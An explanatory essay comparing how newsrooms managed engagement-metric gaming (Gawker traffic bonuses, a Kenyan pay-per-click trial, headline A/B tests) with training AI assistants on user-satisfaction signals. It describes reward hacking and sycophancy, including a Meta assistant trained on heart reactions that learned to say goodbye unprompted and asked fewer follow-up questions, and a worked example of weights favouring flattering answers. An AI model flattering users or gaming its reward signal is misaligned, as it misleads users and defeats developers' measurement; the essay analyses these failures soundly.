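# What newsrooms and platforms learned from managing engagement metrics, and what it means for training AI assistants on user satisfaction

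## Engagement metrics, reward signals and metric gaming

An engagement metric measures what an audience does, such as how many people click on a story, how long they stay on the page, how often they share it, and whether they come back. News sites and online platforms have used these metrics to guide their work for more than fifteen years, partly because the data arrives within seconds and partly because advertising income tends to follow it. But a site can also raise its metrics in ways that don't benefit readers, and editors, engineers and social scientists have worked hard to prevent this.

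Companies that build AI assistants face a similar problem. They train assistants and choose which version to release based on user-satisfaction signals, such as thumbs-up and heart ratings, votes between two answers, and survey responses. They also track return rates, as news sites do. An assistant can win approval by being useful, but also by flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy.

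Engagement metrics and measures of user satisfaction are both proxies for goals that nobody can measure directly, such as a well-informed readership or a user who is better off for having asked. Newspapers and platforms faced this problem first and tried many remedies. How much an AI company can borrow from them depends on how similar the two situations are, which is partly a question of how the metrics work.

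### What newsrooms count, and how the counts reach them

The simplest metric is the pageview, one loading of a page in a browser. Chartbeat, a company that sells audience statistics to newsrooms, counts another pageview when a reader reloads the page or leaves and comes back, so one reader can account for several. The unique visitors metric is meant to count people, but the software usually recognises a person by a cookie, a small file that identifies a web browser, as Pew Research Center notes in its definition of a return visitor. Someone who reads on both a phone and a laptop is therefore counted twice.

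Concurrent visitors, or concurrents, are the people who have the site open right now. According to Chartbeat's *Understanding the difference between concurrents and pageviews*, a visitor who has not clicked, scrolled, typed or moved the mouse for 15 seconds no longer counts as engaged, but remains in the concurrents total until the open tab has been inactive for two hours. Engaged time is the average time that visitors spend actively on the page, which Chartbeat infers from mouse movements, scrolling and keystrokes. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time, which each company chooses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta about training its assistant, counts users as retained if they are active between the eighth and the fourteenth day after first using the assistant.

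Not one of these numbers records whether a reader understood anything.

Newsrooms mostly see engagement metrics on a dashboard that updates as readers come and go. Petre (2015), in *The Traffic Factories*, a sociologist's study based on fieldwork and 75 interviews at Chartbeat, the blog network Gawker Media and The New York Times, describes Chartbeat's dashboard. It showed where visitors came from, how often they visited and what share were on phones, and a dial like a speedometer showed how many people were on the site, second by second. Chartbeat gave the top left corner to engaged time and to recirculation, the share of visitors who go on to at least one more page, and promoted both as metrics that reward good journalism. Many of the writers and editors Petre met at Gawker largely ignored these two metrics and watched the dial. This is interview evidence from one unusually competitive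 company, so it doesn't show how common the habit was. It does suggest that adding a better metric to a dashboard is not enough to displace a more exciting one.

The other means of delivery is the A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Newsrooms routinely use these tests to choose headlines. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) describes the process at The Washington Post. Editors supply two or more headlines for the same story. Chartbeat's software randomly assigns one to each visitor and uses a cookie to keep showing them the same one, while an algorithm steers more of the traffic to whichever headline is ahead. Once a headline leads with 95% confidence on click-through rate (the share of viewers who click), every reader gets it. If there is no clear winner after twenty minutes, the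 site uses the headline with the highest rate. The decision therefore can't take into account effects that need longer than twenty minutes to appear, such as a change in readers' trust in the paper.

### How user feedback trains an assistant

An assistant starts as a base model, trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps in training the models behind ChatGPT. Developers first train the base model to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which they give the model a prompt, have it write responses, and rate each one. The rating is called the reward signal. Developers adjust the model so that responses like the highly rated ones become more likely and responses like the poorly rated ones less likely, and they repeat the process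 many times.

Having people rate every response in such a process would cost far too much, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, explains, so a second model, called a reward model, does most of the rating. Human raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual version, a gap of zero between two scores means that raters should split evenly, a gap of 1 that about 73% of them should prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 that about 88% should. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method from a statistical angle, explains that while developers train the assistant to earn higher scores, they also penalise it for drifting too far from the version they started with.

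Developers can also train a reward model on user feedback, such as thumbs ratings or, in Meta's case, heart reactions, so that it predicts how likely a user is to press the button. This prediction is usually one of several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour and whether users like the answer, and notes that the relative weights of these signals shape the trained model's behaviour.

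Companies also use this feedback to decide which models to release. OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Han and colleagues used one reward model both to predict whether a new version would receive more hearts and to supply a reward during training. A release decision picks among a handful of finished candidates, whereas training adjusts a model over thousands of rounds, each of which can exploit a flaw in the score a little further. If a company uses the same signal for both, a model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a release test that counts them, even if it has become worse in other ways, so the test is no longer an independent check on training.

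### What counts as gaming

Metric gaming means raising a measured number in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the goal it stands for. Managers at Gawker Media, for example, wanted real conversation between writers and readers, so they told writers to join the comments under at least 80% of their posts. Some writers told Petre that it was easy to hit the target with replies like "great point!", which added nothing to the conversation. When a model does the same kind of thing in training, researchers call it reward hacking. The definition of metric gaming leaves out motive because a sincere editor can game a metric without noticing, and a model in training may have no motive at all.

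Many ways of raising a metric are honest responses to an audience, not gaming. A Times editor told Petre that the paper generally published stories about East Asia at 9 p.m. New York time, when readers in Asia were starting their day. Traffic went up because people who wanted the stories found them.

Measurement error is different from gaming. An abandoned browser tab that is counted as a concurrent visitor for two hours makes the figure wrong, but nobody is trying to inflate it. Error becomes gaming when somebody deliberately exploits it, for instance by making pages reload themselves to collect pageviews.

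Fraud falsifies the record, which gaming need not do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economics paper that supplies the main theory below, mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. The resulting scores misrepresented what the students knew. A school that drills the tested skills and drops essay writing has gamed the metric, even though it breaks no rule and its scores are true. The distinction matters because a company can fight fraud with detection and penalties, and measurement error with better instruments, but neither approach stops gaming.

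Petre (2022), in *“Traffic whoring” or simply optimizing?*, an essay adapted from a book on the same fieldwork, reports that journalists sorted uses of metrics into "clean" and "dirty". At the Times, the boundary was roughly between packaging and content. Journalists there considered it acceptable, even admirable, to use traffic data to choose a story's format, place on the page or time of publication, but taboo to use it to choose what to cover. Gawker handled the same unease by separating the dirty work from the rest. In January 2012 its editor announced that for two weeks a different staff member each day would do nothing but chase unique visitors, under a job title crude enough to make clear that the work was not journalism.

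The packaging rule and the definition of gaming sometimes give different answers. A headline that promises something the story does not contain is gaming, even though headlines are packaging. An editor who sees thousands of readers searching for how a new tax works, and commissions a careful explainer, has served them, even though the choice of subject is content. The answers differ because the journalists' rule depends on whose judgement governs a decision, while the definition depends on how the decision affects the goal. Petre thinks the line between packaging and content was never stable, because form carries editorial meaning. Her example is a 2013 BuzzFeed post that told the story of Egypt's political upheaval in 404 words and a series of animated clips from *Jurassic Park*. The format was clearly a choice of packaging, and it appalled other journalists. It was perhaps not gaming if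 it taught something to people who would otherwise have read nothing about Egypt, but nobody seems to have checked. The definition is therefore harder to apply than the journalists' rule. An editor on deadline can tell packaging from content at a glance, but finding out whether a choice served readers takes evidence that the traffic figures do not contain.

Headlines make a hard case, because there the number and the goal can rise together. Shulman and colleagues analysed 7,371 headline experiments at The Washington Post and 22,664 at Upworthy, a site for uplifting stories, and found that simpler headlines, with commoner words and more readable phrasing, drew more clicks. The effects are small: within each test, the correlation between the difference in simplicity and the difference in clicks was 0.055 at the Post and 0.022 at Upworthy. An editor who simplifies headlines on the strength of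 these tests is chasing clicks, and by a strict reading of professional pride that looks suspect. But in a follow-up experiment with 524 people, participants were also clearly better at recognising phrases from the simple headlines some minutes later. They had paid more attention. So long as the simple headline is as accurate as the complicated one, the clicks came from serving the reader better, and this is not gaming. (The experiment tested memory for headlines, though, not for the articles underneath. And professional journalists who took the same test did not show the pattern, which should make editors cautious about trusting their own ear for what is clear.)

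*Negativity drives online news consumption* found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. A negative word may accurately describe grim news, but using one to make a neutral story seem darker is gaming the metric. Because the click-through rate rises either way, headline testing can't separate the two cases without another kind of evidence about what readers got out of the story.

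### Why effort moves to the measured task

People can game a metric without bad character or much cunning. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed why with a model of a worker who splits time between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The strain on the worker depends only on the total hours worked. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output, so an extra hour raises the worker's pay only if it goes to the measured task. In this simple version, any bonus above zero pulls all of the worker's attention to that task. With no bonus, a worker who is content to put in a reasonable day anyway has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks.

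They show that if the unmeasured task is essential, so that the job is worth nothing when the worker neglects it, the best bonus is zero. Their example is a home-repair contractor. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, so a flat fee works best, even if punctuality matters to the owner and the contractor would respond eagerly to a bonus for it. They suggest the same reasoning can help explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. In *Data-Driven Editorial?*, Petre gives journalism's social mission as an example of something indispensable that is hard to measure. Much of a newsroom's work is therefore like the contractor's.

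The argument has a crux, and it is whether the two tasks really compete. In the more general version of the model, the best bonus rate is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task is worth to the employer, C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks; it can even fall below zero. When they help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus grows. A reporter who learns from traffic data what puzzles readers may find it easier to write something useful, and for that reporter a traffic bonus would do less harm or none. So the theory gives no blanket verdict against paying for clicks. It does say that incentive strength,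 meaning how much pay changes when the number changes, should depend on how badly the employer measures everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to other levers, such as giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or restricting the activities that compete with the neglected one.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. The employer is the developer, the bonus is the reward signal, and the AI model divides a limited budget of effort among many dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. They prove that the AI model will put too little effort into the uncovered dimensions, whatever the training method. Sycophancy is one of their examples. When raters struggle to distinguish correct but uncomfortable answers from wrong but pleasing ones, the reward model gives satisfaction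 too much weight, and training directs too much effort toward it. In the proof, "too little" means less than in the ideal division of the same budget. A newer AI model with a bigger budget could therefore improve on every dimension, including the unmeasured ones, and still divide its effort in the lopsided way the theorem describes.

### Goodhart's law and the ways a proxy fails

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Most people know Goodhart's law as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the target, a wording that *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern in 1997.

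El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form holds depends on how the gap between metric and goal is distributed, and that long-tailed distributions, where rare but huge discrepancies occur, are the dangerous ones. There is some evidence for the weak form in AI training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small open models against reward models and found that true quality levelled off but did not crash, and that 41% to 66% of the final gain in score had no matching gain in true quality. They estimated true quality by averaging two stronger reward models, so the study compares one proxy with a better proxy.

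Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and they call for different remedies.

*Regressional* failure is a statistical effect. If a metric equals the goal plus random noise, whatever scores highest is probably both high on the goal and lucky. When the goal and the noise vary equally, a story two points above average on the metric will, on average, be only one point above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, which gets you better players than picking at random, but not the best ones. Every imperfect metric has this problem, but it is the mildest failure because higher scores still predict more of the goal.

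*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation leads to cases where the metric no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Longer engaged time may well mean more interest among ordinary articles, but people who spend ten minutes scrolling up and down a page may be unable to find what they came for. Reward hacking probably fits best in this category, because reinforcement learning produces answers quite unlike the ones from which the reward model learned.

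*Causal* failure comes from acting on the metric directly. Loyal readers may open many pages per visit, but splitting each article into five pages raises pageviews without making readers more loyal.

In *adversarial* failure, other people respond to the metric with their own aims. French colonial officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. The Gawker writers with their "great point!" are another example. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this mechanism with Campbell's law, the principle that the more an institution relies on a number for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt that number.

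### A worked example: two answers and one weight

The effect of incentive strength on a model is easiest to see in figures. In the following case the scores are invented; the weights are the ones that Han and colleagues tried at Meta, although they applied each reward to its own set of prompts and the example simply adds the rewards up. A user asks an assistant about a business plan that has a hole in it. One possible answer plainly describes the hole. The other praises the plan and mentions the hole in passing. The developers compute

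total reward = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × user approval

and have to decide on w, the weight on approval.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | User approval | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

When the weight on approval is w = 0.1, the plain answer scores higher, and training makes answers like it more likely. At w = 0.3, the flattering answer scores higher. Only the weight changes between the two columns, while the users, the two answers and the people or models scoring them stay the same. Leaving approval aside, the plain answer has 0.83 points and the flattering one 0.76, a lead of 0.07. The flattering answer is ahead by 0.50 on approval, so the two tie when 0.50 × w = 0.07, which gives w = 0.14.

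The switch to flattery depends on the weight on approval relative to the weight on helpfulness. If the developers left w at 0.1 but halved the weight on helpfulness to 0.35, the switch would come at w = 0.07, and the flattering answer would already score higher. A team can therefore cause flattery without changing the approval signal, by making other changes that dilute whatever was holding flattery back. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down.

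Even a low weight on approval can reward flattery, because training searches among a great many answers. Suppose a third answer describes the hole as plainly as the first but opens with an undeserved compliment, and scores 0.79 on helpfulness, 0.90 on safety and 0.45 on approval. At w = 0.1 its total is 0.868, which beats the plain answer's 0.860. At that weight, a change raises the total if it gains more than seven points of approval for each point of helpfulness it loses. At w = 0.3, it has to gain only more than about two and a third.

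## Tying pay or reward to the number

Incentive strength is the rate at which a writer's pay rises with traffic, and newsrooms have tried a wide range. With a plain salary, it is zero. Newsquest, a British regional publisher, has offered reporters up to 10% of salary for hitting page-view targets, according to a tweet by its editorial director reported in the journalism trade publication Press Gazette. The strongest incentive is pure pay per click, under which a freelance earns nothing from a story that nobody opens.

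Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, which Wang and Huang extend to AI, predicts that a higher rate of pay or reward for the number will draw effort away from competing work that nobody measures. The theory doesn't predict how fast this happens or how much damage it does. Evidence on those questions comes from an ethnography of one newsroom, an experiment in another, and an experiment on an AI assistant.

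### Gawker's bonus and its $20 ceiling

When Petre did her fieldwork at Gawker Media in 2014, the company tied money to unique visitors in two ways, one of which was a bonus for sites that beat a monthly growth target. The company based each site's target on its recent traffic. A site that beat its target by 12% got a bonus worth 12% of its monthly budget, and the site's editor decided how to divide it among the writers. The bonus was capped at 20% of the budget. Some sites routinely beat their targets by much more than 20%, and the extra visitors added nothing to the bonus and presumably raised the site's later targets.

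The company divided each writer's salary by the number of visitors their posts brought in, and the result had to stay at or below $20 per thousand unique visitors. A writer earning $5,000 a month therefore needed at least 250,000 unique visitors a month. Writers who stayed above the limit for long risked losing their jobs, and those who wanted a raise needed a sustained increase of roughly the same percentage in their own traffic. A leaderboard in the office ranked writers by the visitors they had attracted in the previous 30 days, with green and red arrows showing who was rising or falling.

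So the official bonus was collective and fairly modest, and the strong incentive was the threat to each employee's job. Anyone who looked only at the bonus scheme would have badly underestimated how strong the incentive was.

Writers and editors told Petre that they responded by repeating what had worked before: angry letters from brides and sorority members, cute things that children did, and videos of friendships between animals of different species. One site's editor, surprised by the traffic to a short post about the coming finale of a television series, ordered a follow-up for the morning after it aired, telling the writer, "I don't care what you write, but you need to cover it."

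They also posted constantly. Nearly everyone Petre interviewed could name posts whose traffic had completely surprised them, and one writer compared posting to buying lottery tickets. If traffic is mostly luck, a writer can still control the number of posts. The same writer admitted that keeping the post count up left no time for long, reported features. Site editors said they were glad when someone did write one, but if it drew only 10,000 visitors in a day, they wondered how to make up the shortfall.

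Easy material could bring in a lot of traffic. In Gawker's 2012 trial of a daily traffic shift, the posts written on duty drew 703,476 new visitors in a week, compared with 289,996 for the posts by everyone who was off duty. These figures were counted by Nieman Lab, a journalism research site, and reported by American Journalism Review. One of the successful posts was about a little girl who slapped her mother with a slice of pizza and saved her life.

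The traffic incentives also worked against Gawker's 80% target for joining in the comments. Writers who met the target with a quick "great point!" had good reason to stop there, because time spent on a real exchange meant fewer posts, fewer visitors and a smaller chance of the traffic bonus. The company responded with a second bonus for good discussion, but capped it at 2% of a site's budget, a tenth of the cap on the traffic bonus. Nobody could explain how managers decided who had earned it. Many employees concluded, understandably, that traffic was still what the company really cared about.

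Petre's evidence is 30 interviews with people at Gawker, most of them writers and editors from six of its eight main sites, along with some observation and internal memos. This is good evidence about how the pressure felt and what people said they did about it. It can't separate the effect of pay from that of the leaderboard, or from the fact that Gawker attracted competitive people. Petre also didn't count stories to see whether the mix had changed, and she calls for that work in her conclusions. Some of her interviewees had turned down jobs at places with less traffic pressure because they felt freer at Gawker, where nobody told them what to write as long as their traffic held up.

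### A Kenyan news site changes its contracts

*Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used random assignment to separate the effect of pay from other influences. The research partner was a digital news site in Kenya that published short local and national stories. Its freelancers, based around the country, chose their own subjects and wrote as much or as little as they liked. The site paid them 100 Kenyan shillings, about 96 US cents, for each article its editors accepted.

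On 2 September 2017 the firm put some of these writers on new contracts for five months, without revealing that this was an experiment. The main comparison covers 146 writers, of whom 72 kept the flat fee and 74 moved to pay per click. Another 71 could choose either contract at the start and then had to keep it.

Under pay per click, an article with fewer than 400 views earned nothing. Between 400 and 800 views, it earned 125 shillings per thousand, so 800 views earned 100 shillings, the same as the old flat fee. Views beyond 800 earned 12 shillings per thousand, so an article with 5,000 views earned about 150. The firm chose these rates so that expected earnings, based on past traffic, would match the flat fee. But the contract added risk, since 27% of past articles would have earned nothing under it and about 11% would have earned at least double the flat fee.

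| Average per writer | Flat fee | Change under pay per click | Change in the choice group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles per day | 0.62 | −0.46 | −0.35 |
| Views per day | 724 | +771 | −30 (not significant) |
| Earnings per day, shillings | 62 | −30 | −34 |
| Views per article | 1,320 | +3,925 | +481 |
| Share of articles on politics | 35% | +33 points | +3 points (not significant) |
| Share on national stories | 38% | +19 points | +8 points |
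| Minutes spent per article | 31 | +8 | +11 |
| Editors' rating, out of 5 | 2.69 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

Pay per click increased the views it rewarded. Daily views rose by 107% and views per article by almost 300%, which is nearly a quadrupling, though Balbuzanov and colleagues call it a tripling. Most of the extra views fell in the band that paid 12 shillings per thousand, so writers' earnings per article rose by only 54%. Since they also published 74% fewer articles, their total earnings fell by about half, while the firm had more advertising to sell and a smaller wage bill.

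The fall in output is the opposite of what Petre heard at Gawker, where the hunt for traffic made people post more. One likely reason is who bore the cost of a failed post. A Gawker writer had a salary, and an extra post that flopped cost some time that the company had already paid for. A Kenyan freelance whose article drew 390 views had worked for nothing. Balbuzanov and colleagues think that fear of this risk explains much of the decline, and they have some evidence for it: output dropped sharply among writers who had described themselves as cautious, and hardly at all among those who liked taking risks. (Only 58.5% of writers answered that question.)

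Paying per article is also an incentive, and it rewards volume. The new contract paid for clicks instead of articles, so some of the lost output may be articles that people had written only because each one earned them 100 shillings. The experiment compares paying for articles with paying for clicks, which isn't quite the same as comparing a weak incentive with a strong one.

The choice group makes the output figures more puzzling. Only about 31% of its members picked pay per click. If all of them had stopped writing, output would have fallen by about 31%, unless they had been much more prolific than the rest, but it fell by 56%. Something other than click pay must have put writers off, possibly the procedure itself, since they couldn't submit another article until they had logged in and made a permanent choice. The pay-per-click group didn't have to do this, but they did receive a message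 that their pay was changing overnight, and some may have left for that reason alone.

Writers in the choice group didn't sort themselves well, either. Many with a record of popular articles stayed on the flat fee. Letting writers choose how strong their incentive was brought the firm no extra traffic and left the writers poorer.

### Serving readers or gaming the count

Whether the Kenyan writers gamed the metric depends on the site's goal. Its founders wanted to supply high-quality local news and encourage civic participation, so it is reasonable to judge the results by those aims.

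The share of articles about politics nearly doubled, but a good editor might have ordered the same change, because readers had good reason to want political news that autumn. Kenya's Supreme Court had just annulled the August presidential election and ordered another for October, from which the main opposition candidate then withdrew. The gap in total views was also widest in the first three months, close to the elections, so the effect would probably be smaller in a quiet year.

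Part of the gap in political coverage also came from writers on the flat fee, who covered less politics during the experiment than before it. Balbuzanov and colleagues suggest that writers paid per click got to the political stories first, and editors often rejected a second article on the same subject. If so, the 33-point figure overstates how much pay per click changed what those writers chose to cover.

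The damage is clearest in local news. Its share of articles fell from about 62% to 43%, and total output also fell sharply. A writer on the flat fee produced roughly 0.38 local articles a day, and a writer on pay per click 0.07, a drop of about four fifths. Political articles fell from roughly 0.22 a day per writer to 0.11. These estimates assume that the shares apply evenly to all articles, which won't be exactly true. On average, then, pay-per-click writers published fewer political stories and cut their other coverage even more. A report on a village water supply with 300 interested readers could no longer earn its writer anything, however much those readers needed it. Measured against the site's mission, this is gaming in effect, though the writers need not have thought of it that way.

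The extra eight minutes writers spent on each article seem to have gone into attracting readers. Editors rated each submission for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, without knowing which contract its writer was on, and their ratings didn't change. Two features of the site may have kept the ratings from falling. Editors required headlines to match the article, which ruled out the crudest clickbait. The firm also counted each internet address only once a day, so nobody could earn money by reloading a page. American Journalism Review describes a writer at a Brazilian banking site in 2001 who earned traffic bonuses by repeatedly clicking on his own articles.

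The editing was otherwise light, and nobody assigned stories or steered writers towards neglected subjects. The same contract would probably change coverage less in a newsroom where editors assign the stories.

The findings on tone are weaker than those on topics. Under pay per click, headlines contained 17% fewer positive words, and this result held in all the robustness checks. The number of negative words did not increase. The body text became 58% more negative on a measure that subtracts negative words from positive ones, a result that held in two of three checks. Balbuzanov and colleagues also report an 83% rise in "toxicity", meaning rude or abusive language as scored by a machine-learning program. But the score rose only from about 0.004 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result failed two of the three checks, so it deserves little weight.

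The tone results also call for caution because the researchers couldn't measure tone as they had planned. In *Media and Motivation*, the plan they registered before the trial, Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström (2017) said local auditors would judge whether articles favoured a political party or ethnic group. They meant to recruit the auditors through an online marketplace for small tasks, but found only nine Kenyans registered there, so they used word lists and software instead. These tools can count gloomy words but can't show whether the events were gloomy. The results on views, output, earnings and topics are the ones to rely on, since all four were in the original plan.

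### Hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment with its AI assistant varied incentive strength more directly. To choose a signal to reward, Han and colleagues first compared how closely first-day hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were associated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Hearts were also easy to interpret and plentiful enough in total, so the team chose them.

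The correlation is fairly slight, and it doesn't show that designing answers to win hearts would bring users back. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but someone who enjoys chatting with it will probably both give more hearts and come back more often.

About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Users give hearts mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often as a friendly way to end a chat. The team trained the reward model for hearts on a million examples, a tenth of which had received one. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But its scores barely distinguished factual answers from false ones, and were sometimes lower when the assistant correctly refused a request.

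For the main test, the team then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). They randomly assigned each user to one version, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with weight 0 | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to hostile prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
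| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased with the weight but remained rare. At the highest weight they rose by 28%, from about 1 to 1.28 per thousand messages. For the middle version, the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of less than 1% to one of about 19%, so that weight may have had very little effect. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though they randomised users, and one user can send many prompts.

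Helpfulness, however, fell. Han and colleagues describe the losses as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward model's score are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. If the scale works in the usual way, the gap of 0.25 between the first and third versions means that raters would prefer the first version's answer about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss. Safety got worse as soon as hearts counted at all, but tripling their weight did not reduce it further.

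The assistant also learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts when they leave. In one conversation a user typed gibberish several times, and the version that gave hearts the most weight replied each time by saying goodbye and wishing the user well. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

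This is an example of the causal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Hearts and farewells were correlated in the data because satisfied people said goodbye. Making the assistant say goodbye first doesn't make anyone satisfied, and it may well cut short a conversation the user wanted to continue. Hearts seemed attractive partly because they correlated with retention, yet Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the three versions.

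They classify the version at 0.3 as showing visible reward hacking and the one at 0.1 as free of it. The change appears more gradual in their own figures, where the share of answers with "bye" had already nearly tripled at 0.1, and most of the total increase came at that first step. The problem was therefore growing before a person reading transcripts could spot it. The team's remedy was to try several weights and stop before the hacking became obvious. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer is already helpful enough, which would replace the weight with a minimum helpfulness score.

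### Two tests of incentive strength

Meta's study is the better test of incentive strength alone, because only the weight changed between versions. In the Kenyan study, pay for clicks began, pay for articles ended, and a predictable income became risky, all on the same day. The choice group can't serve as an intermediate level of incentive, because its members selected their own contracts. But the Kenyan study measures quality more credibly, because people who didn't know the contracts rated the articles. Meta's helpfulness score comes from another reward model, which will have its own flaws.

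In both experiments, the rewarded number rose substantially and something the reward left out got worse. In Kenya it was local coverage, and at Meta it was ordinary good manners, such as asking a follow-up question. Meta's middle version also lost a little helpfulness and safety, even though it kept its full weights on both. Han and colleagues put this down to a fixed budget for optimisation. Effort spent on hearts isn't available for anything else, just as the hours Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker spends on one task aren't available for another.

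These differences affect how well newsroom experience applies to AI. The biggest effect in Kenya was that people wrote less, which a model in training can't do. A model also doesn't depend on an income that an unlucky week could reduce. If people wrote less mainly to avoid that risk, this part of the result has no counterpart at Meta.

The writers were also poor at predicting what would be popular. They estimated each article's traffic before submitting it, and in the flat-fee group the average prediction missed by more than 6,000 views. Pay per click didn't make the predictions any better. Writers who can't foresee what will be popular can only make broad changes, such as switching to politics. In training, the reward model scored each candidate answer before any user saw it, over roughly ten thousand rounds of adjustment, so even a correlation as trivial as the one between hearts and "bye"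 could turn into a habit. If the incentives were equally strong, I would therefore expect a model to find narrower and stranger ways of raising the number than a writer would.

Neither experiment shows how strongly to tie pay or reward to the number. The Kenyan experiment tested only one contract. Meta tested three settings, and helpfulness may have fallen more per additional heart between 0.1 and 0.3 than in the first step up to 0.1, but the margin of error is too wide to be sure. Neither team measured the intended benefit to readers or users. Nobody asked the Kenyan readers what they had learned, or checked whether Meta's users were better off for the advice they got.

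### Publishers that gave up traffic pay, and one that has just adopted it

Several publishers decided against traffic bonuses without waiting for experiments. In late 2014 Gawker, which had done more than anyone to popularise the bonuses, turned against them. Digiday's *Publishers sour on traffic-based bonuses* quotes a memo in which Gawker's chief executive, Nick Denton, wrote that the company could never chase viral traffic "as shamelessly as BuzzFeed" and cared too much about its reputation among other writers. A new executive editor dropped the bonus for unique visitors, and a group of senior editors began deciding which sites deserved extra money. Petre notes that Gawker kept the screen of top stories and the traffic counts on individual posts.

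Curbed, a network of blogs about property and food, gave up its traffic bonuses after Vox Media bought it in 2013. Its founder, Lockhart Steele, had been Gawker's managing editor and was more forgiving of such bonuses than Denton. He told Digiday that a bonus can spoil people's work if it leads them to believe that only traffic matters. But he thought the system had made sense in Gawker's early days, when it couldn't afford full salaries for everyone, and that Gawker's mistake was keeping it too long. Forbes kept a version of traffic pay for outside contributors, who earned more for returning readers, while its staff writers received a salary and no traffic bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests a similar split between freelancers and staff.

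In 2015, union pressure led Trinity Mirror, a British newspaper group, to withdraw its plan for compulsory individual traffic targets for regional journalists. Staff feared that the targets would encourage clickbait, and HoldtheFrontPage's *Trinity Mirror shelves plans for individual web targets* reports that union members at five regional centres had voted to strike. The company kept a weaker incentive. Press Gazette reported that team targets would continue, that managers would discuss web traffic with each journalist every month, and that anyone who wanted a personal target could still have one. In the United States, the union at *Sports Illustrated* was the first to ratify a contract that forbids managers to use traffic figures to discipline journalists, according to The Fine Print's *Unions Target Newsroom Metrics and Quotas*.

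Trinity Mirror's retreat didn't last. The company, now called Reach, later set individual targets, and by January 2025 reporters at its national title, the *Mirror*, had to reach 250,000, 500,000 or a million page views a month. Ponsford, in *Nine reasons why Mirror journalists think page-view targets are wrong*, prints the objections that a union sent to the editor on behalf of 47 of them. Some are what the theory would predict, such as the complaint that page views give no credit for cultivating contacts or leaving the office to find an exclusive. Another is that a story's success often depends on who puts it on the homepage or shares it on social media, which reporters don't control, so the target punishes them for other people's choices. The journalists also pointed to 13 stories in two days about a performer who claimed to have had sex with 1,057 men in 12 hours.

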